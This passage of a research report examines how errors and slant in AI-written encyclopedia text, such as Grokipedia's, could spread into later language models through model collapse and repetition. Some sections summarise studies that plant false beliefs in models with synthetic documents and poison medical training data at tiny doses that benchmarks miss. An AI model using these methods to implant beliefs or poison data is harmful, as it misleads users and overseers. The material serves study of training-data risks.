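| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1% | under 0.001% | 1.0 |

The formula holds only for small errors and up to constant factors, so the totals are approximate. In a 20-generation simulation with artificial data, the output dispersed with 10% fresh data, blurred moderately with 50%, and stayed stable with 90%.

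The remaining error is uneven. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), by the same researchers, shows that even a model that learns perfectly drifts if it stops removing noise slightly too early, as image models usually do. The output settles into a fixed pattern that has lost much more fine structure than coarse structure. Language models don't generate text this way, so the result supports the concern about rare facts only by analogy.

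### Selection by an outside check

Developers can also filter synthetic data before training on it. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) tested how much this could help, using a problem whose answers a computer can calculate. They trained a model to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices, five numbers that characterise each matrix, and had it propose several answers per problem. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true answer.

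| Candidates per problem | At least one is correct | The model's own choice is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 19.5% |
| 50 | 60.4% | 19.2% |

At least one candidate was correct for 60.4% of the problems. The model chose the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability, and its accuracy fell slightly as the number of candidates grew.

An outside check adds information because it depends on something other than what the model has already learned. If a model rates 50 answers as equally plausible and a calculation identifies the right one, training on that answer gives the model new information. When the model ranks the answers itself, it mostly selects the ones that fit what it has already learned. If it has learned the false claim that Bill Adair managed the White Sox, it is likely to approve an article that repeats the claim. Grok's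 review of its own suggested edits has this weakness.

The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a share p of the synthetic answers to yes-or-no questions is wrong, and the checker keeps a share φ of the correct answers and ψ of the wrong ones. Correct answers remain in the majority as long as (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that p must be below

1/(1 + ψ/φ)

In Feng and colleagues' theory, a model trained on unlimited generated data is perfectly accurate if the share of wrong answers in that data, before any filtering, is below a certain limit, and always wrong if it is above. Without a checker to filter the answers, the limit is 50%. A checker that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones raises it to 75%, while one that keeps 90% of both leaves it at 50%.

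A stronger model isn't necessarily a better checker. In an experiment on news summaries written by Llama 2, using the newer Llama 3 to select among them gave worse results than using Llama 2 itself. Selecting from a model's output with the same model can therefore sometimes help, and developers have to measure whether a particular checker helps.

### Why encyclopedic claims are harder to check

Mathematics and programming have mechanical checks. A compiler rejects code with invalid syntax, tests run a program on known cases, and a deduction engine can verify each step of a geometry proof. Tests may miss a bug, but their results don't depend on how confidently the model wrote the code.

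Few encyclopedic claims have such a check. A program can detect that a 2017 source is cited for a 2021 death, or that a cited book doesn't exist. But to find out whether a flood closed a bridge in 1931, someone has to look for documents. Circular sourcing can make those documents less independent than they look, which raises ψ in the formula.

A strict check also discards true claims. When *LLMPEDIA* audited articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 30.5% of the claims were unverifiable, and a developer who trained only on confirmed claims would lose all of these. The remaining text would be more accurate but would contain even less about obscure subjects, which are already most at risk in early collapse.

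### How realistic is collapse?

Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic collapse is unlikely because of how developers pretrain large models. Computing power and datasets have grown, filters have improved, and synthetic text is added to human text instead of replacing it, although the human share is falling. The leading laboratories also have large collections of text from before chatbots became common, which they could return to if newer data made their models worse.

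The results on accumulation support Schaeffer and colleagues on average error. But the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests, because Schaeffer also helped write *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and *Collapse or Thrive*. Barzilai and Shamir's proof adds support from outside that group, although they object to the broader claim that accumulation is enough by itself to prevent collapse.

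Other critics argue that even a little synthetic data is harmful. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites *Strong Model Collapse* for the claim that as little as 0.1% can halt a model's progress. Under the regression formula behind that claim, a 0.1% share would cause only a millionth of the lasting error caused by training entirely on synthetic data. The objection is stronger at the much higher shares that some developers now use, particularly if their synthetic text repeats the same mistakes.

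New models have kept improving so far, even though developers deliberately train on a good deal of synthetic text, about 13% of the mix for one of the Laguna models. This is also evidence against a catastrophe, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because developers changed the models, the filters and the amount of computing at the same time.

A controlled study would pretrain otherwise identical models on different mixes of human and synthetic text. Research now extends well beyond children's stories. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes Nvidia's software for generating synthetic data, cites a systematic study of scaling laws for synthetic pretraining text and a guide to producing trillions of synthetic tokens. However, the best mix for one round of training may not be safe over many rounds. It could also lower the average error while removing rare facts.

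Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no work connecting the loss of rare content, as opposed to average error, to whether new data replaces earlier training data or is added to it. They expect some rare content to disappear, so they disagree with the critics less than the argument over the word "collapse" makes it seem.

Old archives protect only what people had already written down. They contain nothing about a company founded in 2026, and an AI encyclopedia may publish one of the first detailed accounts of it. If most later pages about the company draw on that account, more than half of the text about it could be model-written even while the training set as a whole remains mostly human. As in the example of the bridge, a mistake in the first account could then persist however carefully developers had preserved their older text.

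## How errors and slant in reference text affect later models

A model can avoid collapse and still learn errors from its training data, such as the claim that Bill Adair managed the White Sox. In theories of collapse, the original data are the standard, errors included, and later models are judged by how well they keep the accuracy and variety of those data. A low, stable error rate over many generations therefore doesn't show that a model's statements are true.

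### Fluent text, wrong facts

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, tested whether a model can become less accurate on facts while its prose stays fluent. They used Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with a billion parameters, and 8,000 short passages from Wikipedia articles. In each generation, they replaced 25%, 50% or all of the passages with the previous model's continuations and trained the next model on the result. They then asked each model 500 exam questions on history, geography, religion and general facts.

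When all the text was synthetic, the model was repeating the same phrase by the eighth generation. With 25% or 50% synthetic text, it kept giving well-formed answers, but more of them were wrong. When asked why the Spanish had come to the Americas, the fourth-generation model at 25% correctly answered that they wanted to expand Spanish territory. The sixth-generation model answered that they were escaping oppression at home, with a probability of about 94%.

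The decline also depended on the prompt format. On US history, with 50% synthetic text, accuracy averaged 72% when the prompt requested a short answer, but only 41% when it included several worked examples. Some of the accuracy may therefore have dropped because the model handled the prompt poorly, not because it lost facts.

Training on passages about religion slowed the decline on questions about religion. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point over ten generations, compared with more than eight points after training on general passages. This comparison doesn't show how accuracy changed on other subjects.

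The study's main text and appendix define the synthetic share in opposite ways. In the example about the Spanish, the model before any retraining should be the same in all three conditions, yet it answers wrongly in one and correctly in the other two. The general pattern is plausible, but the results for each share of synthetic text need to be replicated.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found much less damage. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the model became more confident, and accuracy among the fifth of its answers it was most confident in fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

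The two experiments differ in too many ways to say which result is more typical. Keisha and colleagues trained on continuations of encyclopedia passages for up to 15 generations, while Sumit and colleagues trained on brief answers for five rounds. Sumit and colleagues also tested on questions that were not in their training pool, so they could have missed the loss of particular facts.

The training method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores words that the model already predicts with high confidence. After five rounds of adding synthetic text, models trained this way had kept more factual knowledge than ordinary ones. When Sumit and colleagues tried it, the model's overall confidence stayed near its starting level but was no better a guide to which answers were right.

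### What makes a false claim stick

Some of the most detailed evidence on how models learn false claims comes from experiments that deliberately teach them such claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on model-written documents that treated a false statement as true. They repeated this for 24 statements, one at a time, and tested whether the model would use the statement in other tasks. For example, after training it to state that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they had it write code for a smart oven.

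The model usually learned plausible false statements from its training. It kept repeating them after a warning that its training had included something false, and during a four-turn debate with another model. It repeated statements that contradicted basic science less consistently. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a false statement explained about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked.

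Many encyclopedia errors are of the plausible kind, such as the wrong doctoral supervisor that Grokipedia gave Richard Evans.

The false statements typically began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or between one and five million tokens. Grokipedia's article on Adair has about 7,500 tokens, far below that range. But many of the test statements contradicted something the model had already learned, whereas an invented detail about an obscure person may not. The researchers also added their documents after the model's main training, when text tends to have more influence. The range is therefore a poor guide to how much text a false claim needs to take hold in pretraining.

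For plausible statements, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single description were enough for the model to repeat a claim when asked directly, but more diverse documents made it much more likely to use the claim in related tasks. A Grokipedia error that reaches news stories, blog posts and chatbot answers might therefore influence a later model more than the same number of identical copies would.

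Repetition can also hide the effects of poor training data. In the pruning test by Myakala and colleagues, the model learned the invented facts despite the contamination. They attribute this to their design, which sampled the fact statements so often that the model memorised them.

### When the training text contradicts itself

A training set may contain both an error and its correction. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested how models handle this by training them from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 50%.

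A model can look better at finding the truth than it is when the correct answer is compared with each wrong answer separately. If the correct answer gets 50% of the probability and five wrong answers split the rest equally, each wrong answer gets only 10%. The study therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers combined. When the wrong answers in the training text followed a pattern that the larger models could learn, the correct answer's share fell from about 55% to about 43%.

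If people make separate mistakes about the year a bridge opened, their wrong answers may be spread over several years, so the correct year can still be the most common answer. Pages that copy an encyclopedia's mistake all give the same wrong year, which can then outnumber the correct one. Opening years also lack the kind of rules that connect one mathematics problem with another, so knowing when other bridges opened doesn't reveal when this one did.

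### A small dose of medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a training set. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language tests didn't change. Developers who relied only on those tests would have missed the problem. The neurosurgeon Eric Oermann, whose team carried out the study, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

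Grokipedia could fill roughly 0.1% to 0.4% of a large training set. If 2% of its text were false, that false text would be 0.002% to 0.008% of the set, two to eight times the share used in the medical study. But Grokipedia's errors are spread over millions of subjects, while the researchers concentrated theirs on medicine, so the effect on any one subject should usually be much smaller. It could still matter for a subject that few other pages discuss.

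Alber and colleagues also compared the models' answers with a database of medical relationships. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but nearly a fifth of the answers it flagged were false alarms. The same safeguard would be hard to build for an encyclopedia, because no comparable database covers village schools or the careers of minor-league coaches.

### Facts that go out of date

A model can also learn a claim that was true when someone wrote it but is now outdated. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities, and trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on sentences about where they lived. In each generation, some people moved, and the next model learned from a mix of current statements and sentences written by the previous model.

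Le compared training every generation from the same original pretrained model with continuing from the previous generation's weights. In the second method, a model could also retain facts without being trained on them again. The table shows the results when 30% of the text was current.

| Share of people who move per generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Continued: correct | Continued: outdated |
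|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

The remaining answers were wrong in other ways. Models trained only on current text got 53% to 55% right. When nobody moved, models that continued from the old weights did better, because each generation added to what the previous one had learned. When many people moved, the old weights also preserved their former addresses.

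Le describes the restarted models with a simple equation. Let φ be the chance that the current text supplies a fact, σ the chance that the model-written text passes it on, and u the chance that it changes. If one model knows a share q of the facts, the next knows

φ + (1 − φ) × σ × (1 − u) × q

With φ = 0.3 and σ = 0.9, the share settles at 81% if nothing changes. If a tenth of the facts change each generation, it settles at 69%, and the model gives outdated answers for about 12%. Using φ and σ measured in the unchanging world, Le could predict accuracy in the changing one to within 2.3 percentage points on average for people mentioned a moderate number of times. The equation didn't work well for models that continued training from the previous weights.

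Grokipedia's long halt in 2026 is a source of this kind of error, since a crawl in September would have collected statements that were true in April but out of date by then. A later crawl could collect the updated text, but the older version may still be in the training set.

### Do models learn which sources to trust?

An editor would normally trust a census over an anonymous forum post for a town's population. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that models might learn a similar preference during training. If so, models might learn less from a site that is often wrong.

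Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to make the people and institutions in them seem more or less credible, but this made no strong difference to whether the model learned a false statement. Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat reduced this learning on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Consistency and direct repetition of the claim mattered more than the apparent authority of its source.

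Developers could make the source more visible by attaching a web address to each document during training. *The SMeL Test* (2025) describes this approach as promising and discusses several experiments that tried it, but they used small, proof-of-concept models. Developers could try it on a larger scale with the addresses stored in FineWeb, though an address wouldn't show that a claim in a newspaper article came from Grokipedia.

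*The SMeL Test* found that models also have trouble judging sources they can see while answering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim reversed the preference. A chatbot that retrieves three blog posts based on one Grokipedia entry could likewise favor the entry's claim over one from a more credible source.

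### Why a copy adds no evidence

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a flood closed a bridge in 1931, so the odds that it happened are 1 to 9. A report of the flood is nine times as likely to appear if it happened as if it didn't. Each independent report of this kind multiplies the odds by nine:

- after one report, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%;
- after two independent reports, they are 9 to 1, or 90%;
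- after one report and a copy of it, they are still 1 to 1, or 50%.

The copy adds nothing because the copyist would have written the same thing whether or not the flood happened.

Readers often can't tell whether a second report is a copy. Suppose an independent source would report the flood with a probability of 90% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. If there is a chance c that the second source simply copied the first, its report multiplies the odds by

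(c + 0.9 × (1 − c)) / (c + 0.1 × (1 − c))

| Chance that the second report is a copy | Probability of the flood after both reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 100% | 50% |

The error from treating pages as independent grows quickly with the number of pages. Ten independent reports would raise the odds to about 387 million to 1, but if one model wrote all ten pages from the same mistaken belief, the odds would still be even. The pages might use different words and have different apparent authors, so even a careful reader could find no sign of their common origin.

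Pretraining doesn't calculate these odds. Every page that mentions the flood adjusts the weights in much the same direction, whether its author consulted an archive or a chatbot. Duplicate removal also misses some reworded copies, and these are the easiest to mistake for separate evidence.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct if they learned from the same pages. If three chatbots each answered 10% of questions wrongly and their mistakes were independent, all three would be wrong on only 0.1% of questions. But if they had all learned the same errors from shared pages on 2% of questions, all three would be wrong on at least 2%, which is at least twenty times as many. Asking a third chatbot would then do little to detect those errors.

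This also affects automated audits, since a model that checks an article from memory may share the writer's errors. Retrieved evidence, which LLMpedia's judge used, helps only if it doesn't trace back to the same source.

### Less variety and more slant

Training on model output can narrow what later models write even when average accuracy holds up. In Sumit and colleagues' main experiment, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% in four rounds. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words. They traced the drop mostly to training twice on each answer, and partly to a common setting that excludes unlikely words. With both removed, entropy stayed almost the same, though they tried this combination only once.

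Filters can make the narrowing worse. In an experiment on Wikipedia text, Le kept the half of the model's output to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten generations, the training text contained 5% of the rare words it had started with, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The model's output also became more repetitive, with 267 different three-word sequences per 1,000 words instead of 940. A filter like this might keep standard biographies and discard unusual names and events.

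*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that repeated training on synthetic instructions improved the skills a model was already good at and damaged its weaker ones. A model's average score could therefore stay steady while it got worse at the subjects where readers most needed help.

Political slant could grow in a similar way. Keisha and colleagues cite Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), who concluded that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. They also cite a 2025 paper by Wang and others, including members of their own team, that describes language models as "increasingly biased media".

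Suppose each model writes text that is one step further right than the text it learned from, and the next model trains on a mix of that text and human text with no slant. If half of the mix is human text, the slant of the training text levels off at one step. If a tenth is human text, it levels off at nine steps. With no human text, it grows by one step per generation without limit. The same calculation applies to a leftward slant.

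This assumes that every model adds the same slant in the same direction. Models from different companies might offset each other, and developers often adjust political answers after pretraining. For the same difference in voting record, Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians differ in political lean about twice as much as Wikipedia's. If a later model learned from those biographies and doubled the difference again, it would be about four times Wikipedia's. But a comparison of two encyclopedias can't show whether a later model would do that.

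The experiments described here used fictional facts, Wikipedia passages, mathematics problems and models' own answers, not Grokipedia. To test Grokipedia's effect directly, researchers could train one copy of an open model on its first release and another copy on the matching Wikipedia articles. With web search turned off, they could ask both models about known Grokipedia errors and have them write biographies of politicians who weren't in either collection. If the Grokipedia model wrote more slanted biographies, it would have learned a way of writing as well as individual claims.

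### Can later models correct the errors?

Later models will probably correct some of what they learn. A training set with Grokipedia's account of a subject will often contain Wikipedia's as well. A model that searches the web can find a correction that appeared after its training ended. Careful reasoning could also reveal that a source predates the event it is cited for.

More knowledge or a larger model may not be enough, though. Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked better on larger models. They also trained a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on false statements and found that having it reason for longer before answering, up to 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. In the cake example, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning.

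Training a model to reason can teach it new errors. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, and developers commonly reward the whole text if the final answer is right. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied what happens to false statements in those steps. Across six open models, 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement.

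Atmakuru and Goyal turned the false statements into multiple-choice questions. After receiving a reward for text containing a false statement, models picked that statement more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements that had received no reward. Models learned statements they had immediately retracted about as strongly as those they had let stand. They also became less likely to decline to answer questions about the rewarded statements. These tests don't show how often a model would state the falsehood unprompted in an ordinary conversation, but the probability of generating it also rose.

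Reasoning can still be useful for checking facts. Developers could reward accurate intermediate steps as well as correct final answers, and a model can use reasoning to compare documents it has retrieved. The models in these experiments are also smaller or older than the best current ones. But if a model reasons only from its weights, more reasoning gives it no new evidence about the 1931 flood.

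Search can provide that evidence if it finds an independent source, such as a contemporary newspaper or the bridge operator's records. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest that a system should trace where each claim came from before counting how many pages support it.

People who check answers can also improve the text that later models learn from. Le illustrates this with a theoretical model in which a correct answer is worth 1, the effort of finding it yourself subtracts 0.3, and asking an AI subtracts nothing. People who find the answer themselves gain 0.7. If the AI is right more than 70% of the time, more people ask it and fewer write down independently established facts, so the next AI gets worse. Accuracy settles at 70%, and people end up no better off than if the AI didn't exist.

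If people can instead check an AI answer at a cost of 0.05, and find the answer themselves only when the AI is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%. Le hasn't tested this with real users, and the result that nobody benefits without checking depends on everyone facing the same costs. Still, it is a practical reason for encyclopedias and chatbots to link directly to original documents, since a link to another summary makes it harder to check the original.
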